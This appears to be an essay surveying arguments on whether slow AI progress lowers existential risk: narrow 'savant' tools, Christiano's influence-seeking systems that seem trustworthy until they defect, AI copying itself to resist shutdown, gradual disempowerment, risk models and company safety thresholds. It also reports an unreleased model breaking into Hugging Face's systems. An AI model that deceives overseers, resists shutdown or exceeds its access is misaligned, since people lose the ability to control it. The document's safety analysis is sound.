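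In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021), a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues that software that far exceeds people in one or a few fields is a more urgent danger than superintelligence. Sotos separates the intelligence that makes decisions from the systems through which it affects the world, such as nuclear weapons or biotechnology. An intelligence needs such systems to hurt anybody, and even an ordinary mind can do harm with powerful ones. Stalin was able to kill a million people in two years because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and could not have done so in Switzerland. Sotos calls the narrow software a "savant" and argues that a person with one could cause any disaster that a superintelligence could cause with existing technology, and could do so earlier.

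Sotos then estimates how much a new attacker adds. If N independent people or machines can each end civilisation, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year, the median time civilisation survives is

ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P)) years

With 3,000 such people, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the median time until one occurs is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same chance shortens the median by 28 days. A tool that increased the number of capable people to 30,000 would shorten it to 23 years. On these assumptions, AI mainly adds to the dangers that weapons and biotechnology already pose, and the most dangerous software is whatever enables the most people to use those technologies to cause a catastrophe.

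The result depends on giving the superintelligence the same P as a human. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a P of 5 percent per year, which is equivalent to adding about 50,000 people. Sotos thinks it more likely that this many people will have the capability before such a superintelligence appears. But if only 3,000 people had it by then, the superintelligence would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. The human numbers are also guesses. Sotos counts roughly 180,000 researchers who published regularly on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and calculates a median of 3.8 years if all of them had the capability. Under that assumption, civilisation would have had only about a 14 percent chance of surviving the eleven years since. Presumably far fewer people have the capability, or almost none of them would try to use it. Sotos also counts a collapse of technology as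 existential, although people might recover from one.

The formula is still useful because it leaves out how fast the tool improves. Once a tool is good enough for people to do catastrophic damage with it, it stays dangerous even if it never improves again, and the number of people who have it matters more than its doubling time. Before that point, speed matters a great deal, since it determines how long people have to prepare and how long the adaptation buffer lasts. Afterwards, further improvement matters mainly because defences improve too. Software owners can run an unchanging flaw-finder on their own programs until it finds nothing more, but a tool that keeps improving will keep finding new flaws.

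People have limitations that an AI might not share. They can catch the diseases they release, they need the power grids they attack, and very few of them want humanity to end. They also have to communicate, buy equipment and trust each other, which gives the police a chance to detect them. These are good reasons to think most misuse would stop well short of an existential catastrophe. Sotos replies that planners should assume the worst of people, because brilliant people can be malicious or ill, and a long record of restraint doesn't help if one person breaks it.

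A state that is already powerful has an army, factories and loyal staff, so it may lack only one thing it needs to dominate its rivals, such as a way to disable their nuclear forces before they can respond. A narrow tool that supplied this could make the state's advantage decisive, even if the tool had taken twenty years to build and never improved again. But rivals would have had those twenty years to discover the tool and copy or sabotage it. If they discovered it but could do neither, they might consider starting a war before it was ready.

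## How slow change could still end in catastrophe

Even without an attack, people could lose control of their future over decades by handing more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take those decisions back. Several writers have described how this could happen without an intelligence explosion. Their arguments make slow progress look much less safe, but nearly all of them require either AI with broad capabilities or a great many AI systems at once.

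### Dangers that come with broad ability

In 2015, Krakovna gave six reasons to fear general AI even if an intelligence explosion were impossible. Researchers, companies and governments all gain from more capable AI, so they will probably keep improving it past human level. An AI with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. People also find it hard to specify what they want. A self-driving car asked to reach the airport as fast as possible will speed unless somebody has specified that speed limits matter. AI can also produce results its designers didn't expect. A program meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, instead built a radio that picked up a signal from nearby computers. Even an AI that understood human values perfectly might not adopt them, just as people can understand what evolution selected them for and still eat too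 much sugar. Finally, a general AI with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of computers, which would make it very hard to shut down.

None of this depends on how quickly the AI became capable, which affects only whether people would fix the problems in time. Krakovna's doubts about that concerned an AI that reaches human level or beyond within months or years, so they apply less if getting there takes fifty years.

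Krakovna's argument needs only one slow general AI, but a slow flaw-finder probably wouldn't be enough. Only the point about copying clearly applies to a flaw-finder, because it is good at breaking into computers, and ordinary computer viruses already spread without any broad understanding. Even on thousands of machines, it could do lasting harm only if a person or a badly chosen goal directed it at the right targets, and it couldn't manage anything afterwards.

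### Getting what people can measure

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a catastrophe in which AI systems mostly do what people trained them to do. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that people can measure quickly. A police force, for example, can count reported crimes more easily than actual crimes. An AI trained to reduce the number of reports might prevent crime, or it might discourage victims from reporting it.

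At first, people notice such failures and choose better measures. But as AI takes over more of the work in companies, courts and government, the system becomes too complicated for people to correct without AI's help, and they have to judge that AI by yet another measure. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for a while, so there may never be a point when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Eventually, human intentions have little effect on where society is going. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". Bostrom used "whimper" similarly, for civilisations that gradually lose what people value.

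The second half of the essay is about AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whichever systems perform well, and a system that seeks influence has reason to perform well because people give more responsibility to systems that do. If people test whether systems seem trustworthy, they also reward systems for seeming trustworthy. Influence-seeking systems could therefore behave well for years. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might cause so many automated systems to fail together that society couldn't recover, and the influence-seeking ones would no longer gain anything by cooperating. There might also be no visible disaster, and generals might give an order one day and find that nothing happens.

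Christiano thinks these problems are worse when progress is fast, but he says he is "scared even if we have several years." He also expects a fast enough takeoff to produce the same failures inside a single AI laboratory, before AI has spread through the economy.

A slow flaw-finder could easily suffer from the measurement problem. If its developers reward it for the number of flaws it reports, it may report thousands of trivial ones and miss the flaw that opens a power grid to attack. But people can compare its reports with real break-ins and can still use their own judgement about everything else. The slow loss of influence that Christiano describes requires AI to do much of society's reasoning, which a flaw-finder would not do. It could, however, provide the cyberattack that sets off a collapse once society depends on automated systems.

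### Small harms and a final trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, contrasts decisive risk, in which a superintelligence abruptly causes the catastrophe, with accumulative risk. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each do limited damage to different parts of society. Damage to one part weakens the others, and society gradually loses its ability to recover from shocks. A shock that it could once have absorbed then causes a permanent collapse.

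Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to agree on basic facts, and AI surveillance has made people afraid to speak openly. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust each other can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

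A slow flaw-finder might be good enough to carry out that cyberattack. The attack ends civilisation in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, but a society with money in reserve and governments that people trust would probably recover after a terrible month. So one narrow system could be the last cause of an accumulative catastrophe, but many others would have to weaken society first.

Whether damage accumulates also depends on speed, because it builds up only if it arrives faster than people can repair it. Suppose AI causes a serious disruption every two years. If people need one year to recover from each, they recover before the next one, and the hundredth disruption is no more dangerous than the first. If they need three years, each new disruption hits a society that hasn't recovered from the last. Slowing AI down so that disruptions came every four years would prevent this buildup, provided they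 didn't also become larger.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its prospects forever. She replies that the world is now much more closely connected, so a local failure can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This is a good account of how far the damage would spread, but it doesn't show how long the damage would last. The pandemic reached every continent, and people recovered from most of its economic effects. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of the theory, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe that isn't existential. The 2040 scenario supports that version better.

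### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a more direct reason why a slow loss of influence might be permanent. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants can't ignore them completely, even if it never holds an election.

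As AI replaces human work, people could lose the bargaining power they had because institutions needed them, and their votes and purchases could also count for less. Institutions already have some incentives that conflict with people's interests, such as profiting from addictive products, and AI may follow these incentives more effectively than human employees did. Losses in one area then cause losses in others. For example, companies that no longer depend on human workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that make them richer. Eventually people may be unable to influence any of the systems they depend on, or even to secure what they need to survive.

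This argument requires neither a power-seeking AI nor a sudden jump in capability. Each step can be a sensible decision, such as a hospital replacing some of its staff with a cheaper system that makes fewer mistakes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds a stage in which people compete against teams of people and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. If the assistants subtly change the values in a team's work, and the team wins because it is more efficient, work that matters to society could drift away from what people want while people are still doing some of it.

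People have often lost political power and later won it back, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as existential only if people have also permanently lost every realistic way to restore it. Both losses could occur while people remain numerous and well off. Christiano described how the loss might become permanent in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). If people delegate their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, that collective will be much more powerful than they are and could stop them from reversing the change.

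A sociological objection is that people would not put up with this for decades. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include plenty of feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, and that society in them slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have organised against technologies, fought over them and changed how others used them. Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of very advanced AI to cause a sudden break in social life, perhaps before the technology arrives.

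This is a strong objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the natural result of slow progress. Local opposition has already stopped some data-centre projects in the United States, and a movement that takes ten years to win an election has a much better chance if AI takes forty years to replace most workers. But resistance doesn't guarantee a good result. Jedlička's argument allows for major conflict, and a country at war may hand more decisions to AI. Christiano's worry that cautious countries would fall behind also still applies, although falling behind does less harm when progress is slow.

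Gradual disempowerment would require AI to replace people in more than one kind of work. If AI replaces only software testers, everyone else still has a job, a vote and a government that needs them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as a danger from many AI systems deeply integrated into society, with no single defining event. Narrow systems could also contribute to this danger. A thousand slowly improving tools, each doing one kind of job, could together do most of the work in an economy. An inspector who assessed them one at a time might correctly approve every one and still miss their combined effect.

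### Whether the ending depends on speed

Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares hold that AI will kill everyone if it becomes superintelligent, however long that takes. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to readers who find steady progress reassuring. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it fairly likely that AI will improve itself with unprecedented speed, but their argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world "until they surpass us."

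Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on the premise that AI will eventually surpass people at steering the world. If it does, and nobody by then knows how to give it the right goals, it makes little difference whether it took five years or fifty. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that stays narrow. A flaw-finder that improves for a hundred years will be extraordinarily good at finding flaws, but the argument gives no reason to expect it to outmanoeuvre humanity at anything else.

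The argument also assumes that people won't solve the problem while they wait. Suppose researchers have a 2 percent chance each year of finding a reliable way to give AI the right goals. Their chance of success is about 10 percent over five years and 64 percent over fifty. Someone who thinks the chance is close to zero in any year can reasonably say that speed doesn't affect the outcome. Anyone more hopeful has a reason to prefer the slower path, even if they are certain that somebody will eventually build superintelligence.

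Yudkowsky and Soares think the speed of AI progress matters to when people should act. In their comparison, human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains but have much the same parts. Human brains grew gradually, yet at some point our ancestors crossed a threshold that let their descendants go to the moon. AI might cross a similar threshold after years of steady improvement, and nobody knows where it is. Waiting until AI is slightly better than people at everything could therefore leave very little time to act.

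Magnus Vinding, who writes on reducing future suffering, disputes the comparison. Vinding argues that much of the gap between chimpanzees and humans came from a single step, gaining symbolic language and the ability to build up knowledge with it. People have already taken that step, so AI can't gain the same advantage over them by taking it. If Vinding is right, there is less reason to expect a hidden threshold, but AI could still surpass people without crossing one. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding accepts that AI might come to dominate the world over decades or even centuries. The values that govern society could become permanently fixed even during such slow growth, though Vinding thinks people may have a better chance of getting them right.

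### Danger per year and danger per step

A slow process can be dangerous because it gives an accident more time to happen. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk comes from being in a particular condition, such as living on a planet that asteroids can hit, and it grows the longer that condition lasts. Transition risk, also called step risk, comes from making a change, such as switching on the first superintelligence. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that the size of a transition risk doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes, so there is no general rule for or against prolonging it.

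If each year in a dangerous state carries the same independent probability p of catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Danger per year | Years exposed | Total danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 22% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 2.5% |

A 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe over five years adds up to about the same total risk as a 0.1 percent yearly risk over fifty years. Making a dangerous process take ten times as long therefore reduces the total risk only if it cuts the yearly risk more than tenfold. If it halves the yearly risk to 0.5 percent, the total rises from 4.9 percent over five years to 22 percent over fifty.

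This calculation assumes that slowing the process makes the dangerous period longer, which is true if AI progress ends the danger. People might be at risk, for example, until AI becomes good enough to repair software automatically. The dangerous period might instead end when people finish some work of their own, such as replacing the vulnerable equipment in power stations. Suppose that work takes twenty years, and a flaw-finder adds a 1 percent yearly danger of catastrophe once it is ten times as good as today. If its skill doubles every five years, it reaches that level after 16.6 years, so people are exposed for 3.4 years and the total danger is about 3.4 percent. If its skill doubles every 3.6 months, they are exposed for nineteen years and the total is about 17 percent. In this case, slower improvement reduces the total danger by shortening the exposure, even if the yearly danger stays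 the same.

Delaying AI also leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats superintelligence as a transition risk. If people survive its creation, it could prevent most later catastrophes, but until then the danger from asteroids, engineered diseases and nuclear war accumulates. If these dangers amount to 0.1 percent a year, a twenty-year delay adds a risk of about 2 percent. The delay still improves the odds of survival if it lowers the risk from creating superintelligence from 10 percent to less than about 8.2 percent. That seems a modest requirement for twenty years of safety research. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought the danger of waiting was low compared with that of the transition to advanced AI, which was a large part of why he found fast hardware progress undesirable.

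### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model

The economist Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner developed the idea of exposure into a mathematical model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the yearly danger at that level. The total exposure X is

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

and the probability of surviving forever is e^(−X). Each stretch of technological development adds its yearly danger multiplied by the time people spend in it. Doubling the speed of progress through a dangerous stretch therefore halves what it adds. If fifty years at 0.1 percent a year became twenty-five years, X for that stretch would fall from 0.05 to 0.025.

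Stopping technological progress is the worst choice in this version of the model. If technology stays forever at a level where the yearly danger is 0.1 percent, there is an even chance of catastrophe within about 693 years, and catastrophe is certain eventually. Speeding up can't prevent this if the danger never falls far enough for X to be finite. If X is finite, faster progress raises the chance of survival, though it may raise the danger over the next few years.

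The result can reverse, so that faster progress makes people less safe, if safety measures don't speed up along with technology. In an example from the paper, technology grows as (1 + t)ᵏ, where t is time in years, and the yearly danger is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². The divisor represents safety measures, which improve at the same rate however fast technology advances. With k = 0.5, X is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is about 14 percent. With k = 1.5, technology grows too fast for the safety measures, X becomes infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

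Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect good policy to speed up too. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should be willing to give up more consumption for safety. Existential risk would then rise at first and later fall. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the theory that pollution rises as a country develops and then falls as people can afford to clean it up. With faster growth, the fall in risk would come sooner.

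They also consider transition risk, where the yearly danger is proportional to (dA/dt)^ζ and dA/dt is the speed of technological change. If progress slows tenfold, the danger per year falls by a factor of 10^ζ but the period lasts ten times as long, so the total exposure changes by a factor of 10^(1 − ζ). At ζ = 1 it stays the same, as in the calculation with 0.1 and 1 percent. At ζ = 1.5 the slowdown cuts the exposure to about a third, and at ζ = 0.5 it roughly triples it. Nobody has measured ζ for AI. It is probably above 1 if new models arrive too quickly for people to learn from one before the next, and below 1 if most of the danger comes from tools that criminals already have.

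Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that people who care only about survival should prefer faster AI development, but this depends on three assumptions. AI must speed up all areas of technology. The danger must depend mainly on the level of technology, or rise not much faster than in proportion to the speed of progress. And policymakers must make the best possible trade-off between consumption and safety. In the abstract of a December 2025 version, they write more cautiously that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high", which leaves open the possibility that growth could be too fast.

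Competition makes the third assumption hard to accept. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier work, objected that countries, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. A company may likewise release a system early because it fears a rival, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear.

Another economic model, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), seems to reach the opposite result. If AI runs the world and does nothing to reduce existential risk, faster growth increases the danger per year. In one version, that danger is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so doubling the growth rate doubles the total exposure over any fixed number of years. But if the danger ended once people reached a certain level of wealth, doubling the growth rate would halve the total exposure, because they would get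 there in half the time. The two models therefore differ more in whether they include a safe level of technology than in how they treat growth.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model concerns technology as a whole, which is its most important limit when applied to the flaw-finder. They say it has no bearing on whether to slow particular kinds of AI or how strictly to regulate the use of existing AI. Someone could accept all three of the model's assumptions, want technology in general to advance quickly, and still want to delay a tool that breaks into power grids until the grids are ready.

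### Starting early in order to go slowly

Altman's preference for short timelines with a slow takeoff also combines speed with slowness, since AGI would arrive soon but then improve gradually. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) concedes that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still. The case for starting early depends on the claim that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely.

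Pausing AI training could increase the danger for two main reasons. First, spare computing power would build up during the pause, which could let AI jump far ahead once developers resumed training. Second, an agreement to slow down at a critical moment might be much harder to reach once more companies and countries were building the most capable models. In 2023, only a handful of Western companies were doing so, most of them acknowledged the dangers, and their projects were easy to find because they needed huge numbers of chips.

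The argument also depends on safety work succeeding during the takeoff. Its supporters hope that each generation of AI can help make the next one safe, which works better if the generations are close in ability. They expect that narrow AI will be enough for this research, that checking a safety proposal will be much easier than inventing one, and that companies will agree to slow down once tests reveal a dangerous capability.

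Commenters challenged nearly every step. One argued that governments could prevent spare computing power from building up by limiting chip production, because production depends on a fragile supply chain and only a few countries would have to cooperate. Another doubted that people could check the safety of systems more intelligent than themselves, because such a system might notice the test and behave differently. A third responded to the hope for coordination by arguing that governments would matter more than companies and would be sceptical of anyone who wanted to transform civilisation within a decade.

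Several years later, parts of the case look weaker. Open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed models in cyber tests, so an agreement among a handful of companies would cover less of the danger. The doubling time of METR's task horizons has also fallen from about seven months to about 3.6, so using new chips as they became available hasn't kept progress slow. It may still have prevented a larger jump, but nobody can observe what would have happened if companies had waited.

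One commenter estimated how acceleration by companies would affect the chance of survival in two possible worlds. In a world where AI safety is very hard and takeoff would be fast anyway, acceleration might reduce the chance from 1 percent to zero. In a world where safety is merely tricky and spare computing power is a major danger, it might raise the chance from 5 percent to 50. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance is 25 percent with acceleration and 3 percent without it. The size of that advantage comes entirely from the guess of 50 percent, but with equal odds, acceleration would improve the average even if it added only slightly more than one percentage point in the second world.

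Another commenter guessed that a pause might give people six more months at today's level of AI but three fewer months during takeoff, because chips would keep improving during the pause while algorithms would not. The commenter assumed that chips and algorithms matter about equally. If safety researchers achieve the same amount each month, the pause gives them three extra months' worth of work, but it does more harm than good if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months now. One participant in the discussion put the ratio at ten. The extra value of those later months depends on whether people can tell when their safety work has succeeded. They can do this fairly easily with a flaw-finder, by repairing the flaw and running the attack again, but they have no comparable test for whether a superintelligence shares their goals.

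## How speed enters risk assessments

AI companies have written speed into their safety rules only for AI research, where safeguards can depend on how fast AI is improving AI as well as on what a model can do. For skills such as hacking or making biological weapons, safeguards depend on what a model can do, regardless of how quickly it gained the ability.

### Thresholds for AI research

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model counts as High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them an excellent mid-career engineer would have in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security.

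A model counts as Critical if it is an agent that does research better than human scientists, or if it speeds up OpenAI's progress fivefold. OpenAI measures the speedup in generations of models, such as the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models. An equivalent step would have to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), at a pace that OpenAI could sustain for several months. Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, because new risks might appear faster than its current oversight could find and deal with them.

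Anthropic (2026) uses a smaller speedup and an older baseline. Its threshold is AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities advance, not the productivity of its researchers. The two differ because progress also depends on having enough chips for experiments.

In a 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic expressed the same idea in terms of effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. It estimated that effective compute for the best models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Fitting two years of that growth into one year would mean a roughly thousandfold increase (35² = 1,225).

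The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of an acceleration that would call for tighter security. It had a separate threshold, which specified no rate, for AI that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

| Company | Speedup | Baseline | How long it must last | Time for a year of baseline progress |
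|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | fivefold | 2024 | several months | about 10 weeks |
| Anthropic | twofold | 2018–2024 | a year | 6 months |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | about twofold | 2020–2024 | not specified | 6 months |

These numbers are hard to compare because their baselines differ. If progress in 2024 was already twice as fast as the 2018–2024 average, OpenAI's fivefold speedup would be tenfold against Anthropic's baseline.

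The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its first policy, from 2023, to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. A rewrite in February 2026 introduced published reports that quantify the risk from all the company's deployed models, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, provides for outside review of these reports. Anthropic also states that it remains free to pause development when the policy doesn't require it to.

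### Whether anyone could tell

By one measure, AI progress is already close to Anthropic's threshold. METR's doubling time has roughly halved, from 7 months to 3.6. But METR mostly tests software tasks, while the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole. The threshold also requires that AI cause the speedup, and companies have also been adding people and chips.

Separating these causes takes judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Establishing that AI has doubled the rate of all AI progress is probably even harder.

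The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes the fivefold threshold for similar reasons. OpenAI doesn't precisely define a generation of improvement or specify how many months "several" means. The post also objects that OpenAI certifies itself. In the safety report for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside evaluator assessed.

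The post's main objection is that the threshold takes effect too late, after about three years' worth of progress. That figure is right if "several months" means seven, since seven months at five times the normal pace yields 35 months of progress, but three months would yield only 15. OpenAI's other criterion for Critical, an agent that outperforms human scientists, could be met before any of this happened, although OpenAI could interpret "superhuman" in many ways.

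As a remedy, the post proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months, as evaluated by an independent body. This replaces a measure of speed with a measure of skill. If two months means about 333 working hours, growing from 27 hours to that level would take around 13 months at the current doubling time. A fixed level is easier to plan for than a speedup that people can confirm only after it has lasted for months. But METR already struggles to pay experts to spend days on a single task, and measuring a two-month horizon would require tasks that take people months.

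These rate thresholds all differ from Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration. A loop with long delays could meet that condition years before any company recorded a twofold or fivefold speedup.

### Thresholds for weapons and hacking

OpenAI's thresholds for biology and cybersecurity do not include rates of progress. In biology, a model is rated High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in making known biological or chemical weapons than the tools available in 2021. It is rated Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make such a weapon without human help when connected to laboratory equipment.

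In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also rated Critical if, given only a goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

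A model can therefore be at the top of the scale for hacking and near the bottom for self-improvement. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity and biology but below High in self-improvement. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for the cyber skills of Astra, a model still in development. *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, making Astra OpenAI's first model at that level.

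OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which launched together, lower in self-improvement than in cybersecurity. In an assessment quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI calls Astra the first model at the High level in self-improvement that it has released to outsiders. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) notes that Sol is below High in self-improvement, although OpenAI rates both models Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore considers Sol dangerous because of what it can do to other people's computers, regardless of how much it contributes to AI research.

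Astra's Critical rating also tested whether OpenAI could respond in time. In April 2025, the company had not yet specified the safeguards that a Critical model would need. In May 2026, when it published a companion document on legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026), it still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Astra approached the Critical threshold that August, sixteen months after the framework was last revised.

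OpenAI worked out many of the new requirements over the following weeks. The work was more urgent because another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold and many Astra projects were waiting for more secure computers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had begun rewriting the framework itself, most of which dated from 2023.

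Other parts of the response are much quicker. OpenAI now aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the work if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. This monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as running the model. OpenAI can thus stop a suspicious process in about an hour, but it needed weeks to set new security standards and more than a year to notice that its framework needed rewriting.

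### How the frameworks would class a slow flaw-finder

An AI that finds software flaws and doubles its skill every five years would fall far below all the rate thresholds. If it contributes nothing to AI research, it would not count as a self-improving system even if its skill doubled every month. OpenAI would instead judge it by what it could break into. It would be rated High, and eventually Critical, at the same levels of skill as a system that reached them in a week.

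When OpenAI decides which capabilities to track, it considers whether a harm was already possible with tools from around 2021. This fixed baseline helps in assessing systems that improve slowly, because it captures the flaw-finder's whole tenfold gain even if that gain comes through many small upgrades.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic set formal thresholds for AI research and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but committed only to keep investigating cyber operations. The flaw-finder could therefore have grown steadily more dangerous without crossing a formal threshold, although the newer risk reports could still cover it. Google DeepMind did include cyber capability in its 2025 framework, but judged it by how much a model would help with high-impact attacks, so speed made no difference there either.

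Suppose instead that a system could do all of an AI company's research, but each new generation took five years because the company had to wait for new chip factories. OpenAI would have to classify the system as Critical if it outperformed human scientists, even though progress had not sped up. Anthropic's rate threshold would not apply, but Google DeepMind's separate threshold for automating a research team would apply, provided the system was affordable.

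All the thresholds apply at levels of harm well below an existential catastrophe. OpenAI defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This leaves a margin of safety, because a system that improves slowly should trigger safeguards long before it could threaten everyone.

The margin doesn't cover harm that many systems cause together. OpenAI tracks a capability only if people would feel the severe harm immediately or be unable to remedy it. Gradual disempowerment could therefore proceed without any company classifying any of its models as dangerous.

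### The disagreement behind short timelines

Forecasters have to estimate how fast AI will change the world, though companies can set thresholds without agreeing on the answer. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) uses differing views of that speed to explain why people who expect AGI equally soon can disagree completely about the danger.

A decade ago, arguments about existential risk were often about whether AGI was more than a century away or might arrive within twenty years. Today, even many people who doubt the risk expect AGI within five or ten years. Cotra suspects that these skeptics expect AGI very soon but think AI will take a very long time to transform the physical world, which means they expect a very slow takeoff or none at all.

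Cotra measures speed against the average pace of discovery over the past twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress at that pace these fields would make in each calendar year if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers.

On a classic fast-takeoff view, little changes at first while AI improves its own software over months. The resulting superintelligence then takes only days, weeks or months to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. On a slow-takeoff view, AI has to automate factories and chip production before the feedback becomes strong, so physical technology speeds up earlier but more gradually. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra thinks most sceptics expect something closer to one year of progress per calendar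 year, or modestly more.

These answers lead to very different estimates of danger. If technology advances at its old pace, a country with a six-month lead in AI is six months ahead in weapons. At ten years of progress per year, it is five years ahead, and at 400 years of progress per year, it is two centuries ahead. In Cotra's view, a lead of centuries would probably give a country a decisive strategic advantage. An AI with similarly advanced technology could also make a deadly disease and survive without people. Slowing AI down looks much more attractive if progress is that fast, because it would give people a year or two to absorb one century's technology before the next arrived.

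Part of the disagreement may be over what "AGI" means. Cotra notes that people with the shortest timelines tend to mean something milder by it, which makes the gap between AGI and superintelligence look longer. Two forecasters could expect the same events in the same years and still report different takeoff speeds. Measuring physical technology avoids this problem because they don't have to agree on when AI became "general".

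Cotra's diagnosis fits arguments about broad AI well, but takeoff speed doesn't determine every estimate of risk. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to cause catastrophe whether it arrives quickly or slowly, and Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose influence without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The yardstick is also of little use for judging a single narrow skill, because batteries and spacecraft could improve at their usual pace in the same year that the flaw-finder became able to shut down a continent's power grids.

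### What researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected a gradual start, with AI first helping programmers, then handling parts of a research project and finally running the whole cycle. They disagreed about what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at AI companies.

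This pattern gives Cotra some support, since the interviewees largely agreed on the path to automated research but not on how fast progress would be afterwards. The numbers don't represent the whole field, though. Only 25 of the 182 people invited by Field and colleagues accepted. The team found people through papers and workshops about self-improving AI and through personal recommendations, so those who take the idea seriously were probably more likely to take part.

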